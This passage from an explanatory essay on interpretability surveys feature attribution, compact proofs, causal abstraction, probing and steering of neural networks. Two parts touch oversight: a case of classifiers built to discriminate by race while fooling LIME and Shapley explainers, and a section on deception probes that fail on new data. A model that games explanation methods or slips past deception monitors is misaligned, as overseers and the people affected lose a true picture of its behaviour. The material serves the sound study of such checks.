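| 15,000 | Income alone |

Changing either her income or her debt alone by up to 6,000 would not get her the loan, but changing both could. For example, she would get it with an income of 34,000 and a debt of 19,000. A program that tested each input separately and discarded any that seemed not to matter would wrongly discard both.

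This makes the search slow for images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixels. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds it up by calculating an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival answer. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the current answer's lead, the program can safely discard the whole group. Because the limits can overstate a pixel's effect, the program may keep some pixels that don't matter, so a slower exact method checks the remaining pixels.

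The combined method found smaller sets than the exact method alone on three of four networks. For one network that recognizes handwritten digits, the average size fell from 280 pixels to 224. For one that recognizes traffic signs, it rose from 313 to 333, although the search took 9 seconds instead of 56. The exact method's sets are minimal, meaning no pixel can be removed, but they are not necessarily the smallest possible, so a different search order can produce a smaller or larger set.

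These sets are causally correct in a limited but provable sense, since they show what changing the inputs can and can't do. They are less satisfying as explanations, because a list of 224 of the 784 pixels in a digit image doesn't explain how the network recognises a 7.

### Compact proofs

Compact proofs give guarantees about the whole model rather than about one applicant or image. Suppose the lender's network accepts any whole-number income and debt from 0 to 99,999. We could check all 10 billion possible forms, but a good explanation of the network can save nearly all of that work. If we can show from the network's parameters that it responds only to which side of each threshold a number falls on, we need to check only six forms, one for each combination of three income bands and two debt bands.

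Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attended much more strongly to larger numbers and copied whichever number they attended to most. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network.

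| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation without a refinement for adding errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Using more of the explanation made the proofs shorter but weakened the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee weakened less when the explanation was more faithful. For example, one simplification treated part of the network as if only the size of each number mattered. Among similar proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks where this was closer to true. In this setting, a better explanation gives either a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

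The last two rows of the table show why a weak guarantee doesn't always mean a bad explanation. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds some number between 0 and 10 to a score and another part subtracts the same number. The total effect is zero, but a proof that treats the parts separately must allow for a loss of 10. The refinement reduces this kind of overestimate. Without it, the explanation is the same but the guarantee is half as strong. Small leftover errors also build up from one part of a network to the next, and the researchers see this as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models.

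Compact proofs can also help settle disputes. The two research teams with contradictory explanations had studied networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed, used it in a new explanation, and turned all three explanations into proofs. The checking program uses an explanation only as a hint, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to run every input. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful guarantee from either of the older explanations.

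This is better evidence than a preference for one explanation over another, but it isn't conclusive. Someone might find a cleverer proof based on an older explanation, and the new explanation gave no such guarantee for the other 55% of the networks.

The standard also excludes explanations that only list what a network does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises earlier work on networks that add numbers as on a clock face for describing one part of the network by going through every input, which compresses nothing.

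The main difficulty is scaling up, because people had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers of a network at once. The resulting guarantees still rule nothing out for whole models, but they are informative for some individual layers. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. When the researchers penalised this during training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, up from 10%.

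Other researchers ask for less than a proof about every input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism observed on one input and proves that it also operates on all inputs within a certain distance of that one. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give up worst-case guarantees and estimate a network's average output from its parameters, without running the network on any inputs. For some levels of accuracy, this took less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed. But it mainly worked on networks with random parameters, which have no learned behavior to explain.

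### Two ways to divide the credit

Many explanations score each input by its share of the credit for an output. The most popular way to calculate these scores comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. We reveal the inputs one at a time and note how much each one changes the output we expect. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

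The calculation requires the model's expected output when only some inputs are known, and there are two ways to compute it. The conditional version ("seeing," in Pearl's terms) averages the model's output over cases in which the known inputs have the given values. The interventional version ("doing") sets the known inputs to those values and fills in the rest from the general population, ignoring any correlation between known and unknown inputs.

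Suppose a model has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and returns *x*₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. We want to explain the output when both are 1.

| What we know | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever input we reveal first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first half the time, so each gets 0.25. In the interventional version, *x*₁ always adds 0.5 and *x*₂ always adds nothing, so *x*₁ gets 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0.

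The same thing happens with the loan model. Suppose an applicant from district N is refused, and her income and debt count as a single input. The overall refusal rate is 35%, which leaves 65 percentage points of credit to divide between her district and her finances. The conditional version assigns about 29 points to the district and 36 to her finances, while the interventional version assigns all 65 to her finances.

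In 2020 Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee described the conditional version as "true to the data" and the interventional version as "true to the model". They argued that the choice depends on the purpose. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity may want to know about every gene that carries information about a disease, including genes the model did not use. A loan applicant needs to know which inputs affect the output of the lender's model.

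Defenders of the conditional version also point out that the interventional version relies on cases that never occur. To calculate the credit for *x*₂, it must run the model with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. Training gives no reason to expect sensible outputs on such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on realistic records but gave harmless answers on the odd combinations that LIME and a popular Shapley program generate. As a result, the explanations made the classifiers appear not to discriminate.

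The case for the interventional version is that an input the model ignores should get no credit. Janzing and colleagues took this side, on the grounds that we can set a program's inputs to whatever we like, however unusual the combination. We can see what is at stake by comparing three models that give the same output in every case that actually occurs:

| Model | Conditional credit for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Interventional credit for *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
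|---|---|---|
| Returns *x*₁ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Returns *x*₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Returns the average of the two | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The conditional version gives the same result for all of these models, so it can't explain how any one of them works. For explaining a model's output, the interventional version seems clearly better, as long as someone checks how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. The conditional version is a correlational explanation, useful for the biologist's question and for finding out how closely refusals follow district lines, but an applicant could easily mistake it for advice.

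### An impossibility theorem

Even the interventional version doesn't tell an applicant what would happen if she changed something. Suppose a model gives a credit score based on one input, the applicant's income in units of 10,000. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's output and some baseline, a property called completeness. If the baseline is an income of 0 and a score of 0, and she has an income of 5 and a score of 5, her income gets a credit of 5. This is true of all the following models:

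| How the score depends on income | Credit for an income of 5 | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 1 per unit | 5 | Score rises |
| Rises to 5 at an income of 4, then stays level | 5 | No change |
| Rises to 6 at an income of 4, then falls by 1 per unit | 5 | Score falls |

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Suppose someone wants to use the credit scores to decide between two claims about how a model behaves close to a given input, such as "earning slightly more helps" and "earning slightly more makes no difference". There can be two models, one fitting each claim, that get exactly the same credit scores. No rule based on the scores alone is therefore guaranteed to do better than guessing.

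The theorem assumes that the method is complete and that it is linear, which means that the credit for a sum of two models is the sum of their credits. Shapley values and another common method, integrated gradients, satisfy both conditions. The possible models must also be varied enough that behaviour near the input does little to restrict behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. Finally, the question must be about a region that is small compared with the range of inputs in the baseline.

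This worst-case result shows that misleading pairs of models exist, not that the networks people train are usually misleading in this way. It also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, including LIME, which users can apply to as small a region as they like. But someone who relies on Shapley values to advise a borrower needs another reason to think the lender's model is well behaved.

Bilodeau and his colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to ask about a model, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, a lender can change one number on an applicant's form and see whether the model's output changes.

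## Proofs and exhaustive tests showing that many explanations can pass a causal test

Changing a number on a loan form shows whether that number matters, but not how the model gets from the form to a decision. To find the steps, researchers have to intervene inside the network. They propose an algorithm, guess which neurons hold its intermediate results, change those neurons, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is a stricter test of causal correctness than changing inputs alone, but when researchers checked very small networks exhaustively, they nearly always found several explanations that passed, and often thousands.

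### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as an equation:

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms, and ω does the same for the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its state should give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

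The standard small example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms for it:

- **A or B, but not both.** Work out whether either input is 1 and whether both are. Output 1 if "either" is true and "both" is false.
- **A without B, or B without A.** Work out whether A is 1 while B is 0, and whether B is 1 while A is 0. Output 1 if one of these is true.

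Suppose a network computes XOR with three neurons in its first layer and two in its second. The second-layer "either" neuron adds up all three first-layer neurons, and the second-layer "both" neuron copies the first-layer "both" neuron. The output is "either" minus "both", and we read anything above 0.5 as a 1.

| A, B | First layer: "A without B", "B without A", "both" | Second layer: "either", "both" | Output |
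|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

We test an algorithm with an interchange intervention, which combines activation patching in the network with a matching change to the algorithm. We run the network and the algorithm on a base input, but set one neuron and the variable it stands for to the values they have on a source input. Then we compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base and source pairs for which the outputs agree. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

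Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (0, 0), and we are testing the second-layer "both" neuron. In the first algorithm, "either" stays true and "both" becomes false, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In the network, the output becomes 1 − 0, which is also 1. The outputs agree for the other 15 pairs too, and for all 16 pairs when we test "either". The first algorithm therefore has an accuracy of 100%.

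The second algorithm also passes the test if we match its variables to the first-layer neurons. For example, with a base of (0, 0) and a source of (1, 0), the "A without B" neuron changes to 1, "either" becomes 1, "both" stays at 0, and the output is 1, as the algorithm predicts. The outputs again agree for every pair.

The test can still reject bad explanations. Suppose we match the first algorithm's "both" to the first-layer "both" neuron. A probe could read the right value off that neuron every time. But the network adds this value to "either" and then subtracts it again, so changing the neuron never affects the output. The network and the algorithm disagree on five of the 16 pairs, so the explanation's accuracy is 69%.

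A variable can also correspond to several neurons at once. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a pair of neurons represents whether two inputs are equal, and the variable is true when the two neurons have the same activation.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Trained networks have the same problem as the artificial network in the table. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it in two ways.

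In the first search, the researchers listed every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, ran each part on its own, and kept the 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could stand for, which is often ambiguous. For example, a neuron that adds A and B has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.5 as true, but "A and B" if we count only values above 1.5. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers required these readings to fit the activations, but not to pass interchange interventions.

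The second search started with only two candidate algorithms for XOR and did use interchange interventions. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The totals overstate how much some of these explanations differ. In the paper's appendix, the researchers tested 56 formulas on another XOR network, and four passed, with 12 mappings in total. One was "A or B, and not both", and another was "not (both or neither)". These two use the same pairs of neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and few people would call them rival explanations. The other two formulas are also relabelled versions of each other, so the 12 mappings reduce to six. Those six still differ in which of two neurons holds "A or B" and in whether the second layer plays a part.

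The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time. Among networks with at least one explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

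Networks trained on more tasks had fewer explanations, up to a point. The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logical operations at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one operation to four, then showed no clear change. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity and probably uses a smaller part of itself for each one.

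Many explanations still passed after better training. Training to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400.

Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, so the researchers searched only part of a larger one. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by a final part with only a few neurons per layer. That final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the rest of the network contains even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that a network trained on real images can contain many valid circuits, although the part they searched was very small.

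Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more component. The two XOR algorithms above each use three operations, so they tie on that count. Description length could break the tie, but only if the encoding happened to give one operation a shorter description than another.

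### Any network, any algorithm

So far, each variable has corresponded to particular neurons. But networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers usually recode a whole layer before they intervene. The recoding, called an alignment map, turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers without losing information. Researchers change one of these numbers and then convert the list back into activations.

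Recoding can produce a variable that no part of the system computes separately. In an example adapted from Geiger and colleagues, a program receives four inputs and checks whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. It stores only two results: whether the first two inputs are equal, and the final answer. If we replace the final answer with "the two stored results match", the new variable is true exactly when the last two inputs are equal. Interventions on this variable have exactly the effects they should, even though the program never computed it separately.

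Philosophers had a similar problem defining what it means for a brain to carry out a computation. An early proposal required only that the brain's states map onto the program's states and change in step with them. Critics argued that this was far too easy to satisfy. A common response was to add causal requirements, but these don't solve the problem by themselves.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be, any network that solves a task is perfectly aligned with any algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

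1. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all possible texts or all images of a given size.
2. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer.
3. At every layer, there must be activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
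5. The network must solve the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a modern language model. The researchers prove that the second almost always holds for untrained transformers, the usual design of language models, if we ignore rounding.

We can see roughly why the theorem holds by numbering the four XOR inputs from 1 to 4. Each input produces different activations, so we can recode a layer as two numbers that each identify the input, giving (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). We can compute any variable of any algorithm from the first number, because the input determines every intermediate result.

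An interchange intervention takes the first number from the source and the second from the base. This can produce a pair such as (2, 3), which never occurs normally. There are 12 such pairs, and we can make the map convert each one back into activations that make the network output what the algorithm would output after that intervention. The network has infinitely many suitable activations, so each pair can have different ones. The alignment is now perfect, but only because the map contains a table of the algorithm's 12 outputs.

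Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, because the theorem doesn't show that researchers would find one in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order Ana, Ben, Ana or Ana, Ben, Ben. The researchers tested models from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released copies saved during training.

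With a complicated map, the algorithm reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. On the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, the most complicated map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. This suggests that the complicated map was performing much of the computation itself.

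Another task used a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With more complicated maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, which on its own would have suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer available there. For one algorithm, which stores the first input unchanged, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their map was not powerful enough, so even complicated maps can fail in practice.

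### Why the causal standard needs a limit on complexity

A powerful enough map can itself compute the algorithm, so a perfect score on the causal test is informative only if the map is simple. Simplicity is therefore part of the test, as well as a way to choose between explanations that pass it.

There is no obvious place to set the limit. Many researchers allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store information as directions in the space of activations. But evidence is growing that models store some things in other ways. For example, some models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. A strict limit may exclude the correct explanation, while a loose one lets false explanations pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. Researchers never settled a similar argument about probes, since a powerful probe can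 learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network.

Testing a map on new inputs helps, but they have to differ from the training inputs in something the map shouldn't depend on. The maps for the name task worked on sentences held out of training, but their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training. A map that had captured how the model keeps track of word order shouldn't depend on the names.

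*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even a linear map can mislead by joining two unrelated parts of a network and making them look like one working part. In a hypothetical example, a model makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, and an extra neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses that neuron.

Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A second number controls the verb: the model writes "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so this number is −1 for both. A researcher tests the sum of the two numbers, which is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman, by giving the man's sentence the woman's sum. This adds 2 to each number, so the gender neuron becomes 0 and the verb number becomes 1. The model now writes "the man are". It looks as if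 the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the gender neuron normally does nothing.

The researchers found a case like this in a real Pythia model with a billion parameters. They also found a more plausible one in how Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. An obvious hypothesis is that it keeps a variable for carrying the one. If so, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find such a variable using rotations, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found one that produced these changes.

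However, the model hardly seemed to need the map. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes make up for missing parts, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses these dimensions. But it is strong evidence against the explanation, and checking only whether the intervention produced the right answer would have missed it. This is why it is useful to require, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that removing a represented property make the model worse at its task.

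### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on AI models has a similar problem. Many methods give convincing explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised a network's parameters and found that pictures highlighting the important parts of an image could still look reasonable. Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that sparse autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features in language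 models with random parameters.

Méloux and colleagues randomised BERT, an older language model, and trained a probe on its activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing. This is possible because a random network still gives different activations for different words, and a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" are usually negative. The probe's accuracy was evidence that the activations contained information about the reviews, but not that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

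They propose comparing every result with the result of the same method on randomised networks. If *r* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is about

(1 + *r*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

They used this test on three probing results:

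| What the probe read | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive, from BERT | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from random networks |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Only the middle layers beat random networks |
| Where places are on the map, from a small Pythia model | The final layers beat models with partly randomised parameters |

The film review result shows that doing better than guessing is weak evidence for an explanation. It does not show that BERT ignores sentiment, because BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and one lucky random network out of 20 is enough to prevent a significant result.

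The same comparison could help set a limit on how complicated alignment maps can be. On the name task, the most complicated map did almost equally well on trained and random Pythia models, so its score is very weak evidence about the trained ones. The linear map's score is more informative because it was much higher on the trained model than on the random one.

But Méloux and colleagues call passing this test "a very low bar". The test cannot choose between two algorithms if both describe a trained network and fail on random ones. It may also miss cases like the verb example, because a trained model does contain information about gender and a way to control the verb, even though the explanation is wrong about how they are connected.

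### Whether there has to be only one explanation

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. Whether a network has a unique explanation depends on which questions the explanation must answer, what forms it may take, and how we measure its errors. Requiring answers to more varied questions leaves fewer candidates, while allowing more forms adds candidates. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report their uncertainty about an explanation instead of presenting the first one that passes.

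Researchers can still draw useful conclusions when several explanations pass a causal test. In the XOR network from the appendix, all four successful formulas use "A and B" and "A or B", or their opposites. All 12 mappings place "A and B" in the same neuron. A researcher could report that with some confidence, while leaving open how the network uses the other neurons.

Some people think an explanation doesn't have to be unique and is good enough if it lets us predict and control the model. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which gives a false picture of how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation based on such an intervention can still be useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the two sides had different goals. They also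 point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions but describe the world in different terms.

Prediction and control are reasonable goals, but an explanation can serve them without being faithful. Someone can use the carry variable in Llama to change 91 to 81, but the variable probably doesn't describe how the model adds when nobody interferes. A researcher who relied on it to predict which sums the model will get wrong could easily be mistaken. An explanation can therefore be causally correct about the tested interventions and still be unfaithful.

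Explanations that seem to compete may also be parts of the same explanation. In the first XOR network above, "A without B, or B without A" describes the first layer, while "A or B, but not both" describes the second. A fuller account would say that the network first identifies which of three cases it has and then combines them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations should account for the whole network or give causal reasons for leaving parts out. This would rule out many partial accounts but make explanations longer.

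Another reply is that results from tiny networks may be misleading about language models. In the experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but networks that did more tasks had fewer. Language models are much larger and do far more tasks, and we don't know which effect is stronger because nobody has counted the explanations of a large model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

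Researchers could also group equivalent explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They use this idea to test whether two networks work in the same way, without first explaining either one. They make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If the networks work in the same way, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variant. The score is 1 if the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 if each is always closer to its own variant.

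They first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built four methods that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and made 100 networks for each method. Scores were high between networks that used the same method. They averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The test also separated two families of language models on a task like the one with Ana and Ben. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that had found different circuits in each family.

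The problem this method is meant to help with also affects the method itself. Sun and Toneva made the variants of the language models by changing components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit. If a model has many valid circuits, a component left out of the one those studies found may belong to another.

Under their definition, the XOR formulas "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are equivalent, because we can turn one into the other by swapping labels. "A without B, or B without A" is different. A network whose only hidden neurons are "either" and "both" fits the first formula but not the third, because its activations are the same whether A or B is the input that equals 1. Grouping equivalent formulas removes the duplicates, but it doesn't tell us which of the two remaining algorithms to choose for a network that fits both.

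## Experiments that change a model's internals

Researchers can test an explanation of a large language model by changing the model's activations and rejecting the explanation if it predicts the wrong output. Many explanations based only on correlation do badly in these experiments. The experiments can also mislead, because a network may respond to an intervention in ways that have little to do with how it normally works.

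### Probes and what the model uses

Probes became popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to read properties such as grammar and sentence length off a network's activations. Critics soon pointed out that a powerful probe can do well by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. Selectivity is their name for the gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, so the high score reflects the probe's ability to memorise more than what the network encodes.

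A selective probe may still read something the network never uses. Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which deletes the information and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. If *h* is the activation and *w* is the direction the probe reads, the new activation is

*h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4), and the probe can no longer detect the property. Researchers usually repeat this with new probes until none of them can detect it. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the deletion changed the network's behavior. Barez and colleagues caution that deletion may damage other information as well, and that a network whose behavior doesn't change may have a second copy of the deleted information elsewhere.

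A more recent test is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to push the output towards a concept. If a probe has found what the model uses, its direction ought to work for steering too, but often it doesn't. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which a simple probe was the best way to detect concepts in the language model Gemma 2. In the same benchmark, asking for a concept in the prompt was better at making the model express it than any method that changed activations.

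Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. For a small push along a direction *v*, the change in the probability of words that express the concept is approximately

σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × Corr(*r*, *Jv*).

Here *J* converts a change in the activation into changes in the scores of possible next words, and *r* is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all other words. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push affects the output. The second, responsiveness, measures how easily the concept can become more likely in this context. It is 0.5 if the concept's words have a total probability of 50%, and about 0.1 if they have 1%. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours those words over others.

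Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of a push by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the push could make the concept less likely. The same direction can therefore work in one sentence and fail in another. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a direction for "green" had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last word.

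Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but median steering performance rose in all four models, from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. Ordinary probes are trained only to detect accurately, so their training doesn't favor directions that affect the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a small study of a single probe, which reads whether a statement is true. The study compared the probe with features from a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 features closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing 16 features from both lists changed the model's true-or-false answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random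 features changed 1%, so the features only on the probe's list did have some effect. The gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half.

A model may use a property even when steering fails. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a probe could detect a medical model's failures, but steering by adding a fixed direction could not correct them. Erasing the information that the probe read made performance 3.6 percentage points worse, so the model apparently used that information.

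### Probes on new data

Probes can become less accurate on new data, as the district explanation of the loan model did when new people moved in. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five probes for deception. Each probe's score is the probability that it rates a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Three of the five scored a perfect 1 on data like their training data, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722.

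This may be because the honest and deceptive training examples contained exactly the same answers and differed only in the instructions to the model. Most of the probes did very well on a new dataset with the same design, but the best score was only 0.706 on a dataset where the answers themselves were deceptive. The probes may have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive rather than deception. Not every deception probe has this problem. An earlier one, used on a much larger model, scored 0.964 on the dataset with deceptive answers.

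Training probes on more varied text can make them much more reliable. Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes with scores above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, they scored about 0.98 on styles not included in their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and that they needed both a new design and more varied data. These improvements make a correlation more dependable, but they don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

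### Automatic labels for features

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to label, so researchers show a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it for a short description, such as "Texas". The description scores well if it predicts which new passages will activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues classify this as evidence of association, because it concerns when the feature is active and doesn't test its effects.

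Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions Texas, but the rest of the model uses it only to choose American spelling. The label "Texas" would get an excellent score for predicting when the feature is active. But turning the feature off would change "color" to "colour" and leave the model's recall of facts about Texas intact.

In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions were often wrong about when a neuron was active, and intervening on the neurons had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied.

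### From Texas to California

A label is much more convincing if it predicts what an intervention will do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

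The researchers found a group of features that seemed to represent Texas. They found another group for California by running a similar sentence about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Activating features for Georgia instead produced "Atlanta".

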